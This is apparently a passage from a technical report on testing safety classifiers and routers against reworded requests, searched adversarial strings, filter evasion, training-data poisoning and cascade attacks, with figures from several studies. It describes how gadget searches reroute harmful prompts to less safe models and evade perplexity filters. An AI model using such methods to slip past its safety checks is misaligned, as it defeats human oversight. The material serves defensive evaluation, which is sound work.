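No single type of rewording drew the most unsafe answers from every model. Six of the 20 comparisons between a reworded form and the original showed a statistically significant difference, and five of those were reductions in unsafe answers. The one significant increase was for GPT-4o-mini, which gave unsafe answers to 7.6% of the requests in English and 13.5% in Chinese. Back-translation lowered the unsafe rate for four of the five models, although some of that drop may come from paraphrases that had lost the harmful intent.

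The averages hid large differences between individual requests. Different requests failed in different forms, so the share that got an unsafe answer in at least one form was well above the rate for any single form:

| Model | Original wording | Worst single form | At least one of five forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 13.5% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 15.1% | 20.5% |
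| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.9% | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 20.0% | 25.1% |

Between 5.4% and 13.0% of the requests got a safe answer in their original wording and an unsafe one in another form. More attempts give more chances to fail, so the researchers sent the original wording five times to two of the models. DeepSeek-V3 changed the text of its answer in 98% of the repeats, but neither model went from a safe answer to an unsafe one. Random variation therefore explains little of the effect, at least for those two models. Lost intent doesn't explain it either. When the researchers counted only variants that kept the intent, Gemini 2.5 Pro's figure fell from 27.8% to 25.9%.

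Rewording also caused errors on harmless requests. The researchers put 250 safe prompts from XSTest, a benchmark for excessive refusals, through the same process. Depending on the model, 6% to 18% of these prompts were answered in their original wording but refused in at least one reworded version. The harmless prompts covered different topics from the harmful ones, so the two sets of rates aren't directly comparable.

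On average, one randomly chosen form exposed 53% of the requests that failed in any of the five forms, and three forms exposed 85%. This doesn't prove that three paraphrases are enough, because a sixth form might have exposed new failures. Three of the four rewordings also relied on the same translation tools. The researchers cut off answers at 256 tokens, which may have hidden some harmful content, and used the same judge to assess intent and safety.

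### Main templates against paraphrased ones

Neuwinger and colleagues tested paraphrases on a much larger scale. They tested seven open models on 500 seeds from WildGuardMix in 44 languages and 200 seeds from HarmBench in 60 languages. For each seed and language, they wrote a main template and two paraphrases of it, then filled each template with up to five sets of details. The figures below are the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer, with the change in percentage points.

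| Model | WildGuardMix, main | WildGuardMix, paraphrased | Change | Change on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.2% | 0.3% | +0.06 | −0.14 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.4% | 0.5% | +0.09 | +0.01 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.5% | 3.6% | +1.11 | −0.55 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.1% | 6.1% | +0.98 | −0.15 |
| Apertus-8B | 9.3% | 10.9% | +1.57 | −1.91 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 9.3% | 11.2% | +1.89 | −0.61 |
| Apertus-70B | 11.7% | 15.4% | +3.69 | −3.10 |

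On WildGuardMix, the paraphrases got unsafe answers from every model more often than the originals did. But for Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS, the increase was only 6 and 9 unsafe answers per 10,000 requests, respectively. With over 300,000 harmful requests per model, even differences this small were statistically significant. On HarmBench, the paraphrases usually got unsafe answers slightly less often.

The researchers think the form of the seeds explains the contrast. A HarmBench seed is one direct sentence, which a paraphrase mostly restates. Most WildGuardMix seeds are long prompts that place the harmful request inside a story or a role, and paraphrasing them can change that story or role. If so, the WildGuardMix result partly measures the effect of revising an attack rather than the effect of rewording a plain request.

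The details put into a template also mattered. Apertus-70B gave an unsafe answer to 14.4% of the WildGuardMix templates when each was filled with one set of details, and to 25.8% when every set was tried. Testing only one version of each template would therefore miss many of the failures.

Both studies measured models' answers, so neither gives a flip rate for a safety router. A model may refuse a request that a classifier allows, or answer one that the classifier would block. A tester can still use the frozen texts to test a router by sending them to its classifier and recording the scores.

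*Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) did measure classifiers that oversee AI agents. Across six kinds of English paraphrase, no guard's overall flip rate was more than 1.4 percentage points above that of a placebo condition. However, polite, wordy phrasing lowered the false alarm rate of Nemotron 3 Nano 4B by 4.8 points and raised that of Qwen 3.5 9B by 3.0, without changing how many harmful cases either guard caught.

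## Counting how often a rewording changes the decision

After the tester runs the frozen set, the log holds a decision for every seed and every paraphrase. A paraphrase flips when its decision differs from its seed's. The same log can produce very different flip percentages depending on what the tester divides the number of flips by.

### Per-variant and any-flip rates

> per-variant flip rate = variants that flip / all variants
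>
> any-flip rate = seeds with at least one flip / all seeds

The harmful half of the running example has 100 seeds with ten paraphrases each. If 50 of those 1,000 paraphrases flip, the per-variant flip rate is 5%, however the flips are distributed across seeds. The any-flip rate is also 5% if all ten paraphrases of five seeds flip, but it is 50% if one paraphrase flips for each of 50 seeds.

When all ten paraphrases of a seed disagree with it, the seed's wording is the exception, and the tester should first reread the seed and its label. When fifty of 100 seeds flip on one paraphrase each, the classifier treats most wordings alike, but half of the requests have at least one wording that changes the route. A roughly random paraphrase has a 5% chance of changing the decision whether five seeds flip on all ten paraphrases or fifty flip on one. But someone who tries all ten can change the route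 for 5 of the 100 requests in the first case and 50 in the second.

The any-flip rate also depends on how many variants each seed has. If every paraphrase had an independent 5% chance of flipping, the any-flip rate with n paraphrases would be

> 1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ

This gives 23% for five paraphrases, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. Real flips tend to cluster on seeds close to the threshold, which slows the rise, but adding variants can never lower the rate. An any-flip rate therefore means little unless the tester also reports the number of variants per seed. If the meaning check leaves ten paraphrases of one seed and two of another, the first seed has five times as many chances to flip, which the tester can correct by drawing the same number of paraphrases from each seed.

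### Score spread

A tester who can see scores can also measure how far they move. The simplest measure is the spread, which is the highest score among a seed and its variants minus the lowest. The captopril question scored 0.31 and its first two paraphrases scored 0.56 and 0.29, so the spread is 0.27.

Rewording flips a decision only when the scores fall on both sides of the threshold, however wide their spread. With a threshold of 0.5, scores between 0.05 and 0.35 produce no flip despite a spread of 0.30, while scores of 0.49 and 0.51 produce one with a spread of only 0.02. The wide spread still matters, because if a provider lowered the threshold to 0.3, some of those scores could end up above it. Raw spreads aren't comparable between classifiers, since one model may give nearly everything a score close to 0 or 1 while another uses the whole range.

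### Flips that introduce or correct an error

A flip can turn a right decision into a wrong one, or the reverse. Suppose the classifier catches 90 of the 100 harmful seeds and misses 10, and the 50 flips divide like this:

| | Paraphrase caught | Paraphrase missed |
|---|---|---|
| Seed caught (900 paraphrases) | 862 | 38 |
| Seed missed (100 paraphrases) | 12 | 88 |

Rewording introduced 38 errors and corrected 12. The classifier missed 10% of the seeds and 12.6% of the paraphrases, and the difference follows directly from the flips:

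> error rate on variants = error rate on seeds + (errors introduced − errors corrected) / variants

This holds when every seed has the same number of variants. If the flips had divided evenly, 25 each way, the classifier would have missed 10% of both, and error rates alone would have shown no effect of rewording. *When Safety Blocks Sense* (2025) similarly criticises how researchers judge defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. They usually report how many attacks succeed and how much the defence reduces the model's usefulness, but not whether it treats rewordings of a harmless request consistently.

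If a paraphrase of a missed harmful request gets caught, that counts as a correction, but an attacker can still use the original wording. For harmless requests, an introduced error is a false alarm, and a correction means that a user whose question went to the fallback could have kept the requested model by phrasing it differently.

### Six guard models and reworded answers

Pinneri and Louizos measured an any-flip rate for six open guard models: two sizes each of Llama Guard 3, Granite Guardian 3.1 and ShieldGemma. They used prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written toxic and harmless statements about social groups. Qwen 1.5 4B wrote an answer to each prompt, paraphrased the answer and rejected paraphrases it judged to have changed the meaning. The guards then scored the answers.

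Their scores run in the opposite direction from the ones used so far, so a score near 1 means safe. The guard labels an answer unsafe if it scores below 0.5. In one example, a guard gave 0.98 to "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." and 0.41 to "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." It therefore labeled the first refusal safe and the second unsafe.

The researchers sorted the original answers into three bins by score: confidently unsafe (up to 0.25), ambiguous, and confidently safe (0.75 or more). The table shows the share of answers in each bin for which at least one paraphrase flipped the decision. The last column shows how often each guard agreed with human labels on a different set of answers, from the BeaverTails benchmark.

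| Guard model | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.00% | 83.33% | 0.25% | 72.49% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.00% | 76.92% | 0.80% | 68.72% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60.00% | 23.55% | 0.06% | 80.77% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 35.71% | 48.58% | 0.77% | 79.94% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.90% | 50.00% | 0.58% | 47.73% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.12% | 51.35% | 0.49% | 47.96% |

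Flips in the ambiguous bin are unsurprising, since a small change in score can move an answer across the threshold. The confidently unsafe bin looks much worse, because between a third and three quarters of its answers had a paraphrase that the guard classified as safe.

### How many answers lie behind the percentages

The paper doesn't report how many answers fell into each bin, but the percentages suggest the counts were small. ShieldGemma 2B's 53.12% matches 17/32, and Granite Guardian 2B's 35.71% matches 5/14. The paper also gives flip rates for all answers that scored below 0.5, and these fit small fractions too: 13/22 for Llama Guard 8B, 31/39 for Llama Guard 1B, and 47/59 for Granite Guardian 8B. All six of these rates can be written with a denominator below 60. Only about one in ten two-decimal percentages can, so this is unlikely to be chance. The true counts may be small multiples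 of these, but each guard probably called only a few dozen answers unsafe. With so few, a handful of odd paraphrases could move a rate by ten points or more.

The confidently safe bin must be far larger. A flip rate of 0.06% requires at least about 1,500 answers, because a single flip among fewer would round to a higher rate. The paper's "average" flip rate is the plain mean of the three bins, so each bin counts equally regardless of size. Llama Guard 8B's average is 44.53%, but if all six guards scored the same answers, the share of answers that flipped for that model was probably only 1% or 2%.

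The high rate for unsafe answers may be more useful than the small rate, since a safety team cares most about answers that a guard should stop. But the high rate may partly result from the researchers' decision to bin answers by the original's score. When a guard calls nearly everything safe, an answer with a very low score may have got it partly because its wording happened to lower the score, and most rewordings would then score higher. A tester can check for this by binning on the paraphrases' average score or on a human label instead.

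Another weakness of binning answers by score is that rescaling the scores can change a bin's flip rate without changing any decision. When the researchers calibrated ShieldGemma 9B by rescaling its scores towards 0.5, every decision at the 0.5 threshold stayed the same, but the flip rate in the ambiguous bin fell from 50% to 3.22%. Their setting turns a score of 0.98 into about 0.69, so many safe answers that never flip moved into the ambiguous bin and lowered its flip rate. Splitting the answers at the threshold avoids this problem. Depending on the guard, 59% to 80% of answers labelled unsafe and 0.5% to 4.3% of those labelled safe had a flip, both before and after rescaling.

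### Whether the paraphrases kept the meaning

One small model wrote and checked these paraphrases, so some of the flips may be correct decisions about texts whose meaning changed. We can't infer how many from the judge's 64% precision, because it was measured on a benchmark where only about a quarter of the sentence pairs were equivalent, whereas a paraphraser should produce equivalent pairs most of the time. If 80% of the paraphraser's candidates kept the meaning and the judge had the same error rates as on the benchmark, about 96% of the paraphrases it accepted would have kept the meaning.

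Even 4% bad paraphrases might be too many for an any-flip rate. With ten paraphrases per answer, about a third of the answers would have at least one bad paraphrase, which could cause a flip even if the guard made no mistake. The per-variant rate would be affected much less, since bad paraphrases could add at most 4 percentage points to it.

A rewording can change the meaning, as one of the researchers' own examples shows. They also had the answers reworded in four unusual styles (Shakespearean, legalese, overly dramatic and pirate talk). When "Don't let anyone in." became "Prevent any unauthorized access.", Llama Guard 8B's safety score rose from 0.21 to 0.90. But the second sentence lets authorised people in and sounds like ordinary security advice, so the higher score may be justified.

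Flips among confidently safe answers were at least sixteen times as common in these styles for every guard. Llama Guard 8B's rate rose from 0.25% to 6.47%, and Granite Guardian 2B's from 0.77% to 49.44%. Part of the increase may come from rewordings that changed the meaning, and few chatbots use styles such as pirate speech. Even so, the flip rate can depend more on the choice of paraphraser than on the choice of guard.

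The handwritten paraphrases are better evidence because people checked their meaning. Llama Guard 8B gave every wording of a refusal an average score above 0.95, but an average can hide a large difference on a single prompt. "Hmm, let's talk about something else!" averaged 0.976, yet on at least one prompt its score differed by 0.99 from that of the original refusal.

All of these tests reworded the model's answer, not the user's request. They apply most directly to classifiers that monitor answers, such as those OpenAI runs during generation. A router that chooses a model before any answer exists receives only the request and its context, so its flip rate could be higher or lower.

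### Five detectors and harmless requests

*Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests* (Punjabi, 2026) tested five classifiers (Granite Guardian, WildGuard, OpenAI Moderation, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4) on paraphrases of 150 harmless requests. At their default thresholds, the classifiers rejected between 5% and 92% of the harmless paraphrases.

These false alarm rates don't show how often rewording changed a decision. If a classifier rejected 92% of the paraphrases and 92% of the seeds, rewording may have made hardly any difference, but if it rejected only 5% of the seeds, rewording caused nearly all the false alarms on the paraphrases. Only comparing each paraphrase with its own seed can distinguish these cases.

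The seeds came from XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard, two benchmarks of harmless prompts that look dangerous, so they would probably cause more false alarms than everyday traffic. In a separate test, *HE-Guardrail* (2026) found that Llama Guard rejected 11 of 805 prompts (1.4%) from AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions, and 22 of 1,000 (2.2%) from OR-Bench. The harder prompts raised the rate, but it stayed far below 92%. The comparison is loose, because the two studies may have used different versions of Llama Guard and different parts of OR-Bench, and *HE-Guardrail* didn't paraphrase the prompts.

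All five classifiers faced the same seeds, so difficult seeds can explain the high overall rates better than the gap between classifiers. More of that gap probably comes from the classifiers' policies and default thresholds. Some developers set a threshold to catch as much as possible and accept the false alarms. At default settings, the share of harmful JailbreakBench prompts that the five caught also varied widely, from 36% to 100%. A provider shouldn't take 92%, or even 5%, as an estimate of what its own users would experience.

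Punjabi also used a wording test that doesn't depend on a threshold. The test ranks a harmless seed and its nine paraphrases by score. If the seed is just another wording of the request, it should be equally likely to take any of the ten places. The share of the ten texts that score at least as high as the seed serves as a p-value, and over many seeds the p-values should be spread evenly. The audit measured the largest gap between the observed distribution and an even one, with 0 meaning a perfect match. For the five classifiers, this gap ranged from 0.13 to 0.28, and the 95% confidence intervals all excluded zero.

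The classifiers therefore scored the original wordings and the paraphrases systematically differently. The cause could be a weakness in the classifiers or the way the paraphraser rewords prompts. XSTest prompts include alarming words on purpose, as in a question about how to "kill" a computer process. If the paraphraser tended to write "stop" instead, the originals would usually score higher than their paraphrases. That would show that the classifiers react to the alarming word, but not that they react to every kind of rewording. Handwritten variants that keep the word could help distinguish these two kinds of sensitivity.

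### Stability across graded rewordings

A router may have many models to choose from, so a flip can take a request to any of several places. Huot, Kaisers and Lapata (2026), in *When is Routing Meaningful?*, measured how often a reworded question goes to the same model as the original. For each question they calculated

> stability = variants sent to the same model as the seed / variants

and then averaged over all questions. With equal numbers of variants, this is 1 minus the per-variant flip rate. Their routers chose models by quality, without regard to harm.

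Each question had five variants, ordered from what the researchers considered the closest to the original to the furthest: typing errors, changed words, changed sentence structure, a full paraphrase, and irrelevant text placed around the question, such as a remark that the sky is blue. On RouterBench, a benchmark with recorded results for 11 models, they tested a router that asks Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to pick the best model. Its stability ranged from 0.589 for paraphrases to 0.617 for changes of sentence structure, so about four in ten variants went to a different model than the original question did.

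Typing errors changed the route about as often as full paraphrases did for every router on this benchmark. The researchers conclude that the routers don't depend on surface features. Alternatively, several models may look equally suitable for many questions, so that almost any disturbance changes the choice. A tester can check this by sending the unchanged question several times. If it goes to a different model four times in ten, the rewording had no additional effect.

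Stability also looks better when there are fewer models. A router that chose at random among 11 models would repeat its choice 9% of the time, and among four models 25% of the time. When the researchers kept only four models with very different strengths, the prompted router's stability on paraphrases rose from 0.589 to 0.663. A simple correction for chance, with N models, is

> (stability − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N)

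This gives 0.55 in both cases, so the apparent improvement on paraphrases disappears. Some improvement remains for changed words, where stability with four models was 0.744. A safety router usually has only two routes and may send 99% of requests to one of them, which makes agreement by chance even higher.

The researchers also tested nearest-neighbour routers, which find the most similar questions in a training set and choose whichever model did best on them. On pools of artificial specialists, each with perfect knowledge of one field and none of any other, these routers were accurate on the original questions, but their accuracy fell almost to chance on reworded ones. A small change of wording could move a question across the boundary between two fields and send it to a specialist in the wrong one. Real models overlap more in what they can answer, so the effect would probably be milder.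 But testing only the original wording would have made the least stable routers look like the best.

As with the guard models, some flips may be justified because the rewording changed the meaning. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote these variants too, and in one of the paper's examples a question about a sore throat becomes a question about "a sore". The prompted router ran on the same model, which may have helped the router recognise the rewordings.

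### A classifier that never flips

A classifier that gives every request the same decision gets a perfect flip rate of zero, however poor its decisions are. All invariance tests have this limitation. Huot and colleagues note that a router that always makes the same choice gets a perfect stability of 1.

Working classifiers can come close to this. The two ShieldGemma models flipped on fewer than 0.6% of confidently safe answers, but they agreed with the human labels on BeaverTails only 48% of the time. A classifier can also flip less often because it has got worse. When Pinneri and Louizos retrained guards to give paraphrases similar scores, one version of the method cut flips partly by pushing the guards towards calling everything safe, and accuracy fell.

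Testers should therefore report missed detections and false alarms alongside flip rates, and count harmful and harmless seeds separately. In the running example, the tester would report that the classifier missed 10% of harmful seeds and 12.6% of their paraphrases, and that its decision flipped on 5% of those paraphrases. The tester would also report the share of harmful seeds for which at least one of the ten paraphrases flipped the decision. The tester would then report the same four figures for harmless seeds, with false alarms in place of missed detections.

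Flip counts alone can mislead when comparing two classifiers, because a provider can reduce flips just by moving the threshold to where few scores lie. At a threshold of 0.99, hardly any paraphrase of an ordinary request would cross it, but many harmful requests would also score below it. A fairer comparison first sets each classifier's threshold so that both have the same false alarm rate on the harmless seeds, then counts flips and missed detections.

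## Testing with fixed strings added to a request

In a gadget test, the tester adds the same string, called a gadget, to every seed instead of rewording each one separately as in a paraphrase test. The gadget is usually a short run of meaningless word fragments, and the seed itself stays unchanged. A gadget that gets most requests past a classifier is more serious than a paraphrase that works for one request, because whoever has the gadget can add it to a new request without searching again.

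The wording of the request doesn't change, so its meaning needs less checking, but the added string must not introduce anything relevant to the decision. *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) used a list of forbidden words for each task when searching for strings. For example, when the task was to decide whether a news text was about sport, the string could not contain "sport", "team" or "league".

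### How a search finds a gadget

Shafran and colleagues start with ten identical tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Their search picks a position at random, tries random replacements there and keeps whichever version the router scores highest. It stops after 100 rounds, or sooner if 25 rounds in a row bring no improvement. The average search settled after 58 rounds, and on the slowest router it took about 31 minutes with one graphics processor.

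The search needs only the router's scores, so it is gray-box in the sense explained earlier, although Shafran and colleagues call it white-box.

To find a string that works on any request, the search scores each string alone. The attacker only needs the string to raise a request's score, and it usually did, although the combined score was often lower than the string's own.

A gadget found on one router can also work on another, especially if their training data was similar. If both routers have learned that rare words and technical fragments tend to appear in hard questions, a string full of them can raise both scores. Zhang and colleagues found some evidence for this explanation. When they added gadgets to simple questions, a router's internal representations of those questions moved closer to those of ordinary complex questions. They examined only one router in this way, using a two-dimensional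 projection, so the explanation is plausible but not proven.

### Four open routers

Shafran and colleagues tested four cost routers from RouteLLM, an open-source project. The similarity router compares a question with past questions. The matrix factorisation router learns a numerical profile of each question and model and predicts how well they match. The other two are a small BERT classifier and a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, called the LLM router below. The researchers set each router's threshold to send about half the questions to the strong model.

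They found ten gadgets for each router and added them to 72 open-ended questions from MT-Bench, 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and 100 school maths problems from GSM8K. They measured the upgrade rate, the share of requests originally sent to the weak model that went to the strong model after the gadget was added. They also tried strings of ten random tokens. Each cell below gives the upgrade rate for searched gadgets, then for random strings.

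| Router | MT-Bench | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 100% / 97% | 90% / 49% | 98% / 58% |
| Matrix factorisation | 100% / 33% | 78% / 6% | 100% / 34% |
| BERT classifier | 100% / 62% | 100% / 14% | 100% / 37% |
| LLM | 73% / 38% | 95% / 68% | 94% / 41% |

The searched gadgets averaged 94% over the twelve combinations, and the random strings averaged 45%. Almost any odd text disrupted the similarity router on open-ended questions, where searching added only three points. On the multiple-choice questions, random strings hardly affected the matrix factorisation router, but searching raised the rate from 6% to 78%. The results for searched gadgets alone would not distinguish these two weaknesses.

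Extra length explains little of the effect. Adding ten copies of one punctuation mark rerouted between 0% and 21% of the maths problems, depending on the router. But length does matter to the search, which made no progress with only five tokens, while 50-token gadgets averaged 98%.

None of the gadgets found by search switched a request from the strong model to the weak one, and they did little damage to the answers. In a smaller run with GPT-4 as the strong model, the share of correct maths answers rose from 62–68% to 85–90%. Some answers included a comment about a jumble of characters before addressing the question.

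### Gadgets on routers the search never saw

On the multiple-choice questions, gadgets found on one open router moved between 16% and 82% of requests on another, with an average of 57%. Random strings averaged 34%, so more than half of this success may have nothing to do with the search. Transferred gadgets moved 74% to 81% of the LLM router's requests, but random strings moved 68%. The evidence of transfer is stronger for the BERT classifier, where gadgets from other routers moved 44% to 56% of requests and random strings moved only 14%.

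Zhang and colleagues also tested transfer, using the maths problems and the same four routers. Gadgets from the other three routers moved at least 86% of requests on the BERT classifier but only 36% to 42% on the LLM router. Random strings did about as well on the LLM router in Shafran's experiment.

Shafran and colleagues then tried their 40 gadgets on commercial routers, using the open-ended questions. Results varied widely:

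- **Unify** sent about half the unmodified questions to GPT-4o and the rest to the cheaper Mixtral 8x7B. The gadgets moved 79% to 91% of the cheaper half to GPT-4o and raised the bill by a factor of about 1.7.
- **NotDiamond** already sent 82% of questions to GPT-4o. Gadgets moved 15% to 21% of the others, but that is only two or three questions out of about 13.
- **OpenRouter** sent 96% of questions to Llama-3-70b. Nine of the 40 gadgets moved all of these to GPT-4o, which raised the cost more than eightfold, and the other 31 moved none.

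A fourth service, Martian, seemed to ignore the researchers' choice of models, so they left it out. These tests date from 2024 and are weak evidence of how the same companies' routers behave today. The OpenRouter result still shows how an average can mislead. An attacker who tries a few gadgets can soon find one that works on every request, but a reader who saw only the average success rate of 22.5% might think that each gadget works on just some requests.

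### Why filtering unnatural text failed

Gadgets look like gibberish, so a natural defence is to reject text that does. Shafran and colleagues measured perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns low probability to the words in a text. For one gadget aimed at the similarity router, a perplexity limit of 55 caught 97% of the altered maths problems and wrongly flagged 3% of the originals.

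They then changed the search to also favour strings whose perplexity was close to that of ordinary questions. The same limit caught no altered questions when they used a gadget from this new search. Across ten gadgets per router, the filter's score for telling altered maths problems from originals fell to between 0.66 and 0.71, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the other two benchmarks, the score was between 0.50 and 0.55.

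The gadgets still worked when changed to evade the filter, but they were somewhat weaker. The average upgrade rate fell from 94% to 81%, and for the similarity router on multiple-choice questions it fell from 90% to 59%. A test that used only the original gadgets would have made the filter look nearly perfect.

### Three goals for an attacker

Zhang and colleagues tested the same four routers against the three goals (higher costs, worse answers and harmful answers), with GPT-4o as the strong model and Mixtral 8x7B as the weaker and less safe one. The table gives results for the gadgets they found using the routers' scores. The first three columns of figures show the share of requests that switched to the model the attacker wanted, out of those that did not already go there. The last column shows the share of all 250 harmful prompts that got a harmful answer, before and after adding the gadgets.

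| Router | Maths to strong model | Maths to weak model | Harmful prompts to weak model | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 99.2% | 94.8% | 92.4% | 42.8% → 73.4% |
| Similarity | 89.6% | 71.4% | 44.8% | 45.2% → 58.9% |
| BERT classifier | 98.6% | 74.2% | 23.4% | 45.2% → 52.4% |
| LLM | 85.8% | 10.4% | 8.7% | 40.4% → 39.5% |

Raising costs was the easiest goal on every router. Lowering quality worked well on three of them, and with the matrix factorisation router the system's score on the maths problems fell from 38.0 to 15.1. In the safety test that router failed badly, while the LLM router barely moved. (Readable triggers did better on the LLM router, moving 35.8% of the harmful prompts.)

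On the other two benchmarks, gadgets meant to send the LLM router's requests to the weak model had the opposite effect. The weak model's share fell from 50% to 32.5% on the multiple-choice questions and to 42.9% on the open-ended ones. When Shafran and colleagues reversed their own search, the LLM router also moved more requests to the strong model than to the weak one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that adding rare words makes almost any request look more difficult. If so, a difficulty score is easier to raise than to lower, but this doesn't show whether strange text would raise or lower a harm score.

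### Half the harmful prompts were already on the weak model

The 250 prompts in the safety test came from 50 harmful questions, each in its plain form and in four jailbreak versions. Zhang and colleagues set each router's threshold at the median score for these prompts, so half of them went to the weak model even without a gadget, which is why over 40% already got harmful answers.

When every prompt went to the weak model, 76.0% got a harmful answer, compared with 10.4% for the strong model. If w is the share of prompts that go to the weak model, and the router's choice has nothing to do with how dangerous each prompt is, the expected rate is

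> harmful answers = 76.0% × w + 10.4% × (1 − w)

When half the prompts go to the weak model, the formula gives a rate of 43.2%, and the measured rate was 42.8%. The gadgets raised that share to 96.2% for the matrix factorisation router, for which the formula gives 73.5%, and the measured rate was 73.4%. The change of model therefore accounts for nearly all of the increase, and the gadgets probably did little to make either model more willing to help.

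The result also depends heavily on the threshold. If a safety router normally sent 1% of harmful prompts to the less safe model, the formula would give a starting rate of about 11%, and a gadget that moved 92.4% of the other prompts would raise it to about 71%. But such a gadget would be harder to find, because most prompts would score further from the threshold. The tested routers were also cost routers, so neither the 92.4% nor the 8.7% is an estimate for a deployed safety router.

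Another set of figures in the paper shows how easily a test can confuse where a prompt ends up with whether the attack changed its route. Attack success rates are 97% to nearly 100% for plain harmful requests, and 0% to 78% for DeepInception, a jailbreak that buries the request in nested imaginary scenes. But for each router, the average rate across the five kinds of prompt is within a tenth of a percentage point of the share of all prompts that ended up on the weak model. The rates therefore seem to include prompts that would have gone there without the attack. Plain requests are short and a cost router may rate them as easy, so they could score near 100% even if the gadgets moved very few of them.

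### A decision model used for safety checks

Liu and colleagues tested Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that is closer to a safety classifier. Jev gives a probability for each possible answer to a developer's question, and developers use it for tasks including routing and guardrails. Common tricks, such as telling the model to ignore its instructions, did not change any correct answers in 10,240 paired tests.

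Strings found by a search worked much better. For each dataset, the researchers searched for one string that would turn a correct "yes" into "no" on ten documents, then added it to documents not used in the search. These strings flipped the answer on 43% of the new documents across datasets, while a neutral note flipped none. Jev also classified records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe, and on that task the strings flipped the answer on 3% of the unsafe records in one dataset and 30% in another.

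One string, found using a question about computer science papers, flipped Jev's answers for 90% to 100% of the documents in five other tasks, including one about sports news. The string may push Jev towards "no" whatever the question is. A provider that uses one model for several checks should test strings found on one check against all the others, since an attacker may be able to find a string using whichever check is easiest to access.

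### Poisoned training data

An attacker who can influence the router's training may not need to search for a string. Lin, Ji and colleagues (2025) studied both kinds of attack in *Life-Cycle Routing Vulnerabilities of LLM Router*. In their white-box test, the LLM router sent 76.5% of simple questions to the strong model when a single string was added. Unlike an upgrade rate, this figure includes any simple questions that the router would have sent there without the string.

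The training attack added a fixed phrase to 10% of the simple training questions and labelled those questions as needing the strong model. Someone could do this by submitting dishonest ratings to a public site that collects comparisons of models' answers. After training, adding the phrase to test questions made the LLM router send 97.9% of them to the strong model, and the matrix factorisation router 85.9%. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 4.8% and 0.2% respectively, so ordinary tests might not reveal the problem, especially on the matrix factorisation router.

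The same attack had no effect on the similarity router, which has no trained parameters, and a longer phrase moved only 1.3% of its requests. Lin and colleagues conclude that routers without training are the most robust. That holds for poisoned data, but Shafran and colleagues used searched gadgets to move requests on the same type of router 90% to 100% of the time. A tester has to check the two weaknesses separately, because a gadget search that starts from random tokens is unlikely to find a phrase that an attacker planted.

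### Cascades

In a cascade, a weak model answers first, and a decision module reads both the question and the answer before accepting the answer or passing the question to a stronger model. An attacker can therefore target the weak model, the decision module or both. In *When Efficiency Backfires*, Sun, Chen and Li (2026) built strings with two parts, one meant to make the weak model make a mistake and the other meant to make the decision module accept it.

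In one two-stage cascade, adding fixed strings to questions cut accuracy from 78% to 21%. The strong model still got 63% right when it received the same altered questions directly, but the cascade seldom passed questions to it because the decision module's accuracy had fallen from 86.5% to 18%. With a different setting, the strings made the cascade pass questions on unnecessarily, which raised token costs by up to 148.9%. The paper also reports that jailbreak success rose by up to 81.4%.

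Strings found on one cascade lowered accuracy on other cascades of open models by 36% to 55% of its original value, and by 17% to 21% on cascades of commercial models. Random strings did noticeable damage here too. Filters helped only partly. The filter that caught the most attacks stopped 79% of them at its strictest setting, but it also wrongly flagged 45.5% of clean inputs.

These results matter for any safety classifier that reads the model's answer as well as the request. A string can change the classifier's decision by changing the answer, so the tester should save the answer given to the classifier.

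### Building a gadget test

The tester first splits the seeds into a search group and a test group, because a string may work on the requests used to find it but fail on others. In the running example, each group could have 50 harmful seeds. The classifier catches 90% of harmful seeds, so about 45 in the test group would normally go to the fallback. An attacker needs a string only for requests that the classifier catches, so the search looks for strings that lower the scores of caught seeds in the search group below the threshold.

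The tester should set the limits of the search before starting. Shafran and colleagues tried 32 replacements a round for up to 100 rounds, which gives a maximum of 3,200 candidates per gadget. Liu and colleagues allowed 2,000 queries to find a string that worked on a single document, and that search took about two minutes. If one version of a classifier gets a longer search than another, it may look weaker just because the tester tried harder. Both versions should get the same number of candidates, string length and number of restarts.

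Each gadget also needs a matched control: a random string with the same number of tokens, in the same position, drawn from the same list of tokens. If the search favours natural-looking text, the control should look equally natural. Ten gadgets and ten controls on 45 seeds make 450 requests of each kind. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| String added | Reached the requested model | Got a harmful answer |
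|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 45 (0%) | 1 of 45 (2%) |
| Random | 45 of 450 (10%) | 18 of 450 (4%) |
| Searched gadget | 135 of 450 (30%) | 36 of 450 (8%) |

The classifier's general sensitivity to odd text accounts for 10 of the 30 percentage points, and the search accounts for the other 20. The tester should also report the result for each gadget, because a few may work on every request, as happened on OpenRouter.

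Changed routes and harmful answers need separate columns because they measure different parts of the system. The requested model may refuse most of the harmful requests that reach it, and the fallback may answer a few that the classifier correctly sent there. If the provider later trains the model to refuse more often, the harmful-answers column will improve even though the classifier is as easy to fool as before.

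## Testing with plain-language cues and surrounding text

In a steering test, the tester adds readable text to a request and checks whether the route changes. Unlike a gadget, which few people would type by accident, this text resembles what ordinary users write every day, so a failure can affect people who don't know a router exists.

The added text can work in three ways. Suppose the student with the captopril question adds one of these:

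- **A request for a route.** The student says that the question needs the most capable model.
- **A cue of style or topic.** The student introduces the question as revision for a pharmacology exam.
- **Surrounding text.** The student pastes in two encyclopaedia paragraphs about vipers and leaves the question as it was.

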